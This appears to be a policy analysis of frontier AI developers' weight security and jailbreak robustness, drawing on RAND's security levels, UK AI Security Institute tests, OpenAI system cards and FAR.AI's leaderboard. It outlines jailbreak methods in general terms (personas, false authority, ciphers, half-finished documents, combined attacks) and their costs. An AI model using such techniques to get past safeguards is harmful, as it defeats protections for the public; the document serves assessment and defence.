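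| Greatly assist severe cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 | "Moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced attackers |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | As in the row above |

SL2+, Google's own addition to the scale, is SL2 plus measures such as background checks and a security team on call at all hours, meant to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google DeepMind (2025) first attached security levels to capabilities in February 2025. It raised the level for misuse risks to SL2+ in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change.

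Google DeepMind gives a reason for each security level, and some are better than others. It stops at SL2+ for biological weapons partly because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to those people or post them online. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, and concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Here it at least weighs the benefits of security against the drawbacks, though its conclusion depends on defenders adapting in time.

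Google does not claim in any of this that it meets the levels. Google DeepMind says that its security may commonly exceed them and that it tests its infrastructure by attacking it. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the lists of measures, which makes it harder to check whether a level has been met. It may also accept less than the recommended level if its security matches what other companies give to similar models. This can be sensible for one company, since a thief who fails at Google could steal an equivalent model elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the whole field can stay at a low level without any company being at fault. Judge Hand saw the same problem in letting an industry set its own standard.

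Anthropic's policy has a different weakness. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on one of the company's periodic reports, notes that the policy's four threat models do not include offensive cyber capability. Yet the commentary finds that cyber developments led to more of the report's changes than anything else, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

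OpenAI is harder to match to a published security level. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "High" security standard without specifying which attackers it should stop, and left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. This indicates which companies held copies at the time, but not how well they guarded them.

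### Outside estimates and known incidents

The most direct estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5 and deals with the companies' security staff. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at about the end of SL2 and the start of SL3. Thiergart said a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much lower, but didn't say which companies were at which level, and noted that nobody had stated this publicly. The estimate is an informed guess, now 18 months old, by someone whose job is to argue for more security.

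According to the talk, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, although Thiergart expected the practice to decline. Keeping weights off local devices is one of RAND's SL2 measures, so any developer with weights on laptops in May 2025 was missing a basic measure at a level on which RAND's experts agreed. It would help to know how many developers did this, and with which models.

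*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by an outside critic, argues that a company's weights can be no safer than the computers that hold them, and Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. If that includes teams at its cloud providers, the critic thinks Anthropic has probably broken the promise, because a provider's staff may be able to reach the machines. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, responded to the post. The disagreement was over whether the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders also covers people who work for a cloud provider. The critic relied only on published documents, so the argument shows mainly that Anthropic's promise was ambiguous on a point where its security may be weak.

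Real incidents are better evidence than estimates, but few concern weights. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. The documents were not weights, but the case shows that insiders are a threat even at a company with a strong reputation for security.

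In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key for things outside their assigned work. The models they reached included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Access remained possible for several weeks, and to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had taken any weights.

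This incident shows that Anthropic's controls on suppliers had failed and that an outsider's tip revealed the failure. RAND's SL3 measures require a company's supply chain to be about as secure as the company itself. The incident does not show that Anthropic's weights were exposed, because the model was misused through its normal interface.

A lack of known thefts is weak evidence about whether model weights are well protected. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A developer could also fail to notice that its weights had been stolen, because copying them leaves the original in place.

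### What was feasible, and when

In 2024, RAND named eight urgent priorities for frontier developers:

- a security plan aimed specifically at preventing theft of the weights
- keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems
- letting fewer people have access
- making the software through which staff use the weights resistant to copying
- a programme against insider threats
- several layers of defence, in case one fails
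- testing by outsiders who can imitate serious attackers
- confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a chip is using it

RAND judged most of these measures feasible within about a year if a company made them a priority, and found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them. Confidential computing was the hardest of the eight and was not ready for full commercial use in mid-2024. Most of the others belong to SL2 or SL3, so a developer could have had much of SL3 in place by mid-2025. A developer that still lacks these measures in December 2026 needs a good explanation or an adequate substitute.

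If Thiergart was right, most developers in May 2025 were somewhat behind that timetable, but not disastrously so. They have since had another year and a half to catch up. The most important unknown about weight security is whether they used that time. Each developer could say whether it did without revealing much.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. Thiergart's task force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice in the industry doesn't reach SL5. A developer that lacks SL5 today is not falling short of what is practicable, because nobody knows how to reach that level yet.

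A developer that cannot yet meet SL5 could still have failed to prepare for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the SL5 task force's standard, published in March 2026. Its 43 controls cover only measures that take years to put in place, and the aim is to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. To stop such an attacker, a developer would need buildings constructed like government facilities for intelligence secrets, a network with no outside connections, and at least two authorised people present whenever anyone is in the protected area. It would also need AI chips that protect the weights even when someone has compromised the computer around them. Current commercial chips don't fully do this, and chip makers need years to add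 such features.

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to operate at that level now. Much of the burden of SL5 is slower research, which a company would bear only after switching. Preparing means designing sites that could meet the standard, negotiating security features with chip makers and building a programme to vet staff. The expense is substantial, especially for the buildings, but much smaller than that of running the whole company under SL5, and a developer that skips these steps cannot catch up quickly later. In judging whether a developer has done what is practicable, failure to start preparing is therefore stronger evidence against it than failure to finish.

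There is little evidence about which developers have begun this work. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head for their contributions, but note that this does not mean either endorses the draft. Both companies at least know what the work involves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company had chosen and begun two "moonshot" security research projects by 2 April 2026. The public version omits some details for security reasons, so an outsider cannot easily judge whether the projects match the scale of the problem.

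### The levels that developers call necessary

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt SL4, which lies between the basic measures and SL5, once a model can greatly speed up AI research. The company considers this threshold met if it sees AI double the normal rate of progress or expects it to. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed from current ones. By the company's reasoning, the industry needs roughly SL4 now or will soon.

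Anthropic has conceded that the risk is serious enough to call for SL4, though it has not promised to reach that level unilaterally. Falling short would therefore not break a promise, and HSE's approach would not hold a company to its own higher standard anyway. But the concession settles much of the benefit side of the calculation, leaving feasibility and cost to be assessed.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement of the new policy, reports the company's reasoning that it may be unable to implement higher security levels alone. The summary cites RAND's words "currently not possible", but RAND wrote them about SL5 and did not say the same of SL4. Thiergart also distinguished the two, saying that SL5 requires industry and government coordination, "unlike security level four and below". SL4 is still harder than SL3. RAND expects it to demand many more compromises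 on productivity and convenience, and some of it depends on confidential computing. An assessor can fairly treat SL4 as difficult and expensive, but RAND's statement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind make nearly the same argument about the drawbacks of acting alone. Anthropic fears that if it paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but insists that the whole field must adopt it, because one company's security would do little good if an equivalent model were easy to steal elsewhere.

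As with delaying a launch for testing, this argument excuses a single company more than it excuses the whole industry. Both companies say, in effect, that the stronger protection is worth having if everyone adopts it. If they are right, the industry's security for the most capable models will fall short of what is practicable unless companies act together. They may need a government to make that happen, particularly where some competitors are in other countries.

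The companies could do more to show that they mean what they say. Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It has promised to delay development as needed if it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment stops Anthropic from using competition as an excuse in the one situation where the excuse would be plainly false, but it doesn't require a delay in a close race.

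### Ideas as well as weights

Even excellent weight security would not protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some thieves may want these more than weights, because they can use them to build the next model, while stolen weights give them only the current one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to such insights. It reports that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

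Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and someone can reveal one in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of obtaining them. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting the information available to any one person or system.

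Their conclusions about timing resemble those for weights. The first two levels consist of ordinary good security measures, which most frontier developers might already have. Companies could probably begin on the third level today. The fourth and fifth would require major changes to how a company works, and perhaps government help. The researchers advise any company that may eventually need those levels to start planning now for the parts that take longest.

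### Reasons for doing less

The most serious objection to stronger security is that it would slow research. Limits on who may use the weights also limit who can experiment with them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, and training one model across several distant data centres might become impossible. Thiergart, who favours SL5, thinks that the strict compartmentalisation usual in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

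This objection is stronger at higher security levels. It could justify delaying SL5 until a model is dangerous enough to need it. It is weaker at SL3, because RAND found that good software can let researchers do most of their work on a model without being able to copy it. It is a very weak argument against removing weights from laptops.

Developers also depend on cloud companies for computers and on a few suppliers for chips, and they cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. These are good reasons why a developer might not reach the top of the scale, but they don't justify neglecting what it does control, including its choice of provider and the security terms of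 its contract. Relying on cloud companies can also help at the lower levels, because modern cloud services come with many protections, as RAND notes.

Secrecy is harder to assess from outside. Publishing defences in detail would help attackers, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap. But a company could let an independent auditor examine its systems and publish only the security level the auditor found. A company with poor security might reasonably fear that even this would attract thieves, but one with good security has no such fear, so silence is weak evidence of poor security. Anthropic has promised an outside review whenever a risk report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer will see nearly everything and will comment publicly on the quality of the company's reasoning.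 The review could cover weight security, but it would not necessarily place the company on RAND's scale.

RAND observes that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value. An assessor should therefore judge Mistral or DeepSeek on whether publishing a model was reasonable, rather than mark them down for leaving the published model unguarded.

A developer that plans to release its weights openly still needs security, because an attacker may want to damage the model instead of stealing it, for example by tampering with its training data or weights before release. Thiergart argues that sabotage will become more tempting as rival countries catch up, because a country with an equally good model gains little from theft but could gain a lot from setting a competitor back.

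## What it means that every leading model has been jailbroken

Most people who want dangerous help from a model can open an account and ask for it, without having to steal the model's weights. Developers rely on refusal training, classifiers and account bans to stop them. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model help anyway. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak across a wide range of forbidden requests.

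### The British government's tests

The broadest public evidence on how well these safeguards hold comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has been testing frontier systems since November 2023. It works with the leading companies on its safeguard tests, in which its experts pose as attackers. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that these experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

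The experts also recorded how long each jailbreak took, which is more informative than whether they succeeded. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert searched each for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The older system took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The newer one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

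Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute doesn't name them, so an outsider can't tell whether one company improved or a more careful company happened to release its model later. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for one expert, which would hardly deter a well-funded group. The test measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

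The improvement was uneven. The institute found that even among very recent releases, some systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could be much harder to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other subjects. One reason is that a developer may build a classifier for a single subject, which leaves the others less protected. Another is that some subjects have few harmless uses, so a developer can block them broadly without inconveniencing many people. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

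A model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable. The new model may even be easier to exploit if the classifier monitoring it has not improved as well.

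In February 2026 the institute also reported an automated attack on such safeguards, so an assessor now has to consider more than the hours an expert needs to break them.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI's system cards (its name for model cards) give later results, mostly on cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

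The next model did no better on this point. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the institute tested the model in several rounds while OpenAI fixed the problems the institute reported, and it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

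Unlike a criminal, these testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and they could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. An ordinary attacker would probably need more hours than they did. But there are many more attackers in the world than staff at the institute, and those attackers have months to try.

OpenAI also attacked GPT-5.6 itself, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best resulting universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI added further defences, it succeeded on none.

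This example shows that a "jailbroken" model can still have substantial protection against misuse. The attack did not impair the model, but the classifiers and other defences still stopped most of what an attacker could have done with it. The final figure of zero applies only to that attack, though, and the institute was finding others.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 became broadly available. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), new training techniques made it "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model withstood in OpenAI's test with a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of its generation, but GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra.

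| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

The low figures for the older models don't measure how the products customers used would have performed, because OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 left out the classifiers and other defences around the model, and the later test appears to do the same. The attacks may also have been chosen because they worked on earlier models, which would make any new model look good by comparison. A fixed set of attacks also can't measure how well a model resists someone who changes the attack after each failure.

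Other results also show an improvement, though a less dramatic one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, drew up requests that a model ought to refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added defences against them.

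In its account of the jailbreak testing for Astra, OpenAI mentions no test by the UK institute. That is a pity, because the institute had broken every earlier system it tried and could have shown whether the improvement holds up against the same testers. Private testers are useful, but OpenAI chose them and set the criteria.

The improvement did not last either. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out in mid-November, and OpenAI disclosed that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. OpenAI rates both models at its highest level of cyber capability. The regression fits the institute's finding that robustness doesn't follow from capability, and suggests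 that a developer has to work for robustness again with each new model.

### How severe a jailbreak has to be

If every leading model can be jailbroken, one more jailbreak alone isn't enough to decide whether a model should be on the market. The US government faced this problem in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. It lifted the restriction some weeks later.

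OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. At the US government's request, it began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). By 9 July the model was broadly available, although the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing. A rule against releasing any model with a universal jailbreak would have stopped GPT-5.6 and every system in the institute's report. A government that wants to restrict some models and allow others therefore needs a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one.

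When testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks, then how well the model still performs, because some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. It ranks a jailbreak that works on nearly everything and leaves the model as able as before as more serious than one that works on a single question or produces confused answers.

How much a jailbreak's breadth matters depends on what the attacker is trying to do. A serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Needing a new jailbreak for each would make the work slow and laborious, which is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single failures. It argues similarly that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with laboratory problems, so frequent refusals and bans would get in the way even if the model gave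 a few harmful answers. This is plausible for novices, who need the most help. It is less reassuring about an expert who lacks one crucial piece of information, and OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 includes experts.

A severity rating should also account for how long the jailbreak keeps working and who knows about it. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break protects the public quite well if each attacker has to repeat the work, but poorly if one person can post the result for everyone. In the institute's comparison, the expert who needed only 10 minutes just had to find and apply a method that was already public. A developer's speed in finding and closing jailbreaks can therefore matter as much as how hard they are to discover.

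In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers, published a severity scale for jailbreaks. If developers report their results on a common scale, outsiders will be able to compare them. For now, a claim that testers found no serious jailbreak depends heavily on the company's own definition of one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked its private testers for attacks that worked on multiple examples, as a first filter before longer tests. For Astra, OpenAI described the criteria in terms of breadth and retained ability. The change may well be an improvement, but it makes "none found" in September hard to compare with the findings in July.

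### From broken safeguards to a finding of fault

The fact that every leading model has been jailbroken does not by itself show that developers are doing too little. Under the British test, an assessor has to point to a better measure that the developer could have taken, and no developer has a public system that is known to resist the institute's experts. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all of today's frontier models. If that is right, blaming a company because its model can be broken at all means blaming it for not doing something nobody knows how to do.

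A developer that can't build an unbreakable safeguard can still decide who gets to use the model. OpenAI already allows some users more than others. Ordinary users of Astra got a working result on 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a software flaw can be used in an attack), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. But the public still gets the same underlying model, with safeguards blocking some of its abilities, so a good enough jailbreak might recover them. Keeping the most capable model from the public altogether would avoid that problem, but the public would lose all its harmless uses. Whether that loss is grossly disproportionate depends on how dangerous the model is, which a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure.

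Differences in how hard models are to jailbreak are much better evidence than the fact that all of them have been jailbroken. Testers can similarly open any safe eventually, so they rate safes by how long each one resists an expert with tools. A manufacturer isn't negligent just because its safe can be opened, but if its safe lasted ten minutes and a competitor's lasted seven hours, customers would want to know why.

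On these grounds the case against the weaker developers is fairly strong. Some recent systems gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others resisted specialists for many hours, so better defences were already in use. The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of defence at several companies, including safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. A company that released a poorly defended model in late 2025 could have known about all of these, since their general design was publicly known. It might still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous or that the defences cost too much, and the case isn't complete without an estimate of that cost.

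The institute believes these differences arise because the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources the developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. It also says that companies choose which of their systems get their most advanced defences. If this is correct, companies with weaker safeguards could improve them by trying harder, which is close to the criterion in the practicability test.

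The institute's opinion is the best-informed one available, because it has worked with the safeguards of many companies and can see things that outsiders can't. It has no obvious reason to flatter or attack any of them, although it does depend on their cooperation. But it hasn't published a measure of effort, such as staff numbers or spending, to compare with its attack times. The R² of 0.097 rules out one rival explanation, that models become more robust simply by becoming more capable, but there are others. Some companies may have better ideas, or customers who tolerate more refusals. The figure also comes from a competition on attacking AI agents, not from the expert-hours tests, so the two results may not measure quite the same kind of robustness. The institute is probably right about the large differences, but it would be unwise to use its opinion to explain small ones.

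The evidence against the strongest developers is more mixed. They can't copy a more robust rival if none exists, but each developer's safeguards can be compared across subjects. A company that makes biological misuse hard but leaves other misuse easy has shown that it knows how to defend a model. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 show a gap between subjects. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

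Part of that gap is defensible because security professionals use many of the same methods as attackers, so blocking cyber requests as broadly as biological ones would stop a lot of useful work. GPT-5.6 already blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that this inconvenienced harmless users. The company also argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access helped defenders more than attackers. That argument is weaker for Astra, which OpenAI considers able to develop new attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

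If new training methods could raise resistance to a fixed set of biology attacks from about 6% in GPT-5.6 to 97% in Astra, the next model, then 6% was far below what refusal training can achieve. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol improved almost as much, so the methods don't seem to need the largest model. The side effects were modest. In OpenAI's test, the share of harmless biology requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. With safeguards on, the share of harmless requests that got through in SecureBio's test fell from 99% to 95.3%.

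The leap changes the standard for later models. Since September, a developer whose model performs like GPT-5.6 on such a test has had a published example of something much better, though not instructions for reproducing it. That includes OpenAI, and GPT-6.2 was new plant in HSE's terms, so the regression in November deserves more attention than the existence of another jailbreak. The leap doesn't prove that OpenAI was at fault in July, when the new methods may not have been ready and GPT-5.6 had other layers of defence around it.

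The institute's report avoids comparing named companies, which makes it harder for an assessor to reach a finding about the whole industry. Its results show that some developers lag behind others, as in the second pattern of the three-firm example. They don't show whether the company with the strongest biological safeguards also has the strongest cyber safeguards. If different companies lead on different subjects, each could learn from another and the first pattern applies. The institute presumably has the data to tell which pattern holds. It could publish the best attack time for each subject and the number of companies that fall well short of it, without naming anyone.

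### Open-weight models

How long a jailbreak takes hardly matters for models whose weights anyone can download. The institute notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any classifiers that came with it. The developer also cannot ban anyone from using the model.

Closed models are not always much harder to break than open-weight ones. In the institute's tests, attacking open-weight models took about as long as attacking the less well defended closed systems, or the less well defended subject areas on other systems. A company that keeps its weights private but barely protects the model gets little benefit from doing so, though it can still improve its safeguards later.

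As with weight security, an assessor should judge an open-weight developer by what it decided before release, since no known safeguard would give its model the jailbreak resistance of the best closed systems. The developer could have tested the model with its refusals removed, as a malicious user would run it, and kept a dangerous model closed. It could also have left harmful material out of the training data, so that an attacker had less to unlock. The institute reports early evidence that filtering the data this way can prevent a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but it considers the method's precision and effectiveness still unclear. For now, an assessor can reasonably expect a developer to have tried it on a model with worrying biological abilities, but can't assume that it would have worked.

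Open-weight models also limit how much closed developers' safeguards can reduce risk. At the end of 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general capability. Once an open model can give the same dangerous help, strengthening the safeguards on a closed model removes little risk. The institute still thinks strong safeguards on the most capable systems are worthwhile, because they delay when dangerous help becomes easily and widely available. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable software or strengthen public health measures.

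An assessor weighing a safeguard against its cost should count that delay as the benefit. For a closed model well ahead of every open one, several months of protection against a severe harm could justify considerable expense.

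## What stronger safeguards cost, and who already runs them

FAR.AI, an AI research non-profit founded in Berkeley, has named the companies whose safeguards it compared, which the UK institute has not done. Anthropic has published enough about one of its own safeguards for an outsider to try to estimate its cost.

### The same attacks on four models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the flagship models of four companies in summer 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI, now part of SpaceX. They started from 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and internet forums. Some techniques hide a harmful request in a half-finished technical document for the model to complete. Others add a persona, a false claim of authority or a simple cipher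 that a filter may not decode. Almost none of the techniques work alone, so the team combined them. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

The team paired these attacks with 360 forbidden requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. Half were technical questions with little plausible innocent use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it failed on more than half. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and then on all 72. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a subject's 72 requests. Automated graders checked that each answer complied, stayed on the question and contained specific harmful content.

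| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

The conditions were close to identical. The team tested Gemini about two weeks before the others and let Claude and GPT reason less in the first round, which should have made those two slightly easier to break. The graders missed about 24% of the successes that human labellers confirmed, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because labellers confirmed no successful jailbreaks when they checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

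The dollar figures are less certain than the ranking. FAR.AI calculated them by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, and assumed that the attacker already has its toolkit. The team also estimated what an attacker would pay to find and confirm a single jailbreak, with an allowance for near-duplicates. Outside biology, the estimate was $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject, and $102 to $206 for Grok. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay up to $6,200 for Gemini. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every assumption the team tried.

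Biology was the exception. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. The expert had found ten for the previous model, Grok 4.3, so xAI strengthened its biology safeguards between the two versions and left the other four subjects about as open to attack as before, or more so. FAR.AI writes in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a $58 attack on Grok worked "across every domain we tested", but its own full results contradict this on biology.

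Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it and because the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer there. In chemistry, international conventions already list the weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, described a similar gap in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, saying that it took about five hours to break safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes to break those on other harmful content. Gleave's reasons explain why biology came first, but not why two companies had still not protected the other subjects by July 2026, when two of their rivals had.

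### A minimum built from rivals' defences

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure. FAR.AI chose a level that developers could reach with defences that other companies have publicly described and already run in their products. These defences include classifiers on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's.

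This is more direct evidence of practicability than a framework's grade, because it covers three of the four things an assessor has to prove. It measures current protection under a common attack, identifies two working examples of something better, and shows when they were deployed. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Grok 4.5 came out about a year later and was new plant in HSE's terms, so xAI can't cite the difficulty of retrofitting.

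The standard also lists attacks to resist instead of equipment to install. A developer with a good substitute for classifiers would therefore pass, and the assessor would not have to look for substitutes separately. But FAR.AI tested from outside and couldn't see which layer stopped an attack. Timm and colleagues infer that the strong results came from more than a year of work on layered defences. That is likely, but Google also reports using several layers, so layers alone are evidently not enough.

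No regulator has recognised the Minimal Standard, so it isn't yet good practice in HSE's sense. The example of two companies also isn't enough to show that the expense is reasonable for the others.

### Replies and later results

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

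Shah's objection has some force. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would have helped an attacker. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). FAR.AI measured scope and gave a rough idea of ease, but it left capability mostly untested. Outside experts also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives questions were. They agreed much more about the cyber questions, and when people checked 92 failed cyber attempts, the graders had counted none of them as successes. Gemini's cyber result is therefore harder to dismiss than its chemical one.

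FAR.AI's test excluded adaptive attacks, which matters more for the two winners. Its attacks did not change when the model refused, whereas a patient attacker's would. The UK institute's testers, who could adapt their attacks and had inside information, were still breaking GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards around the time GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test. The two results are consistent if GPT-5.6's safeguards resisted attacks that can be assembled from public forums but failed against skilled people who kept trying.

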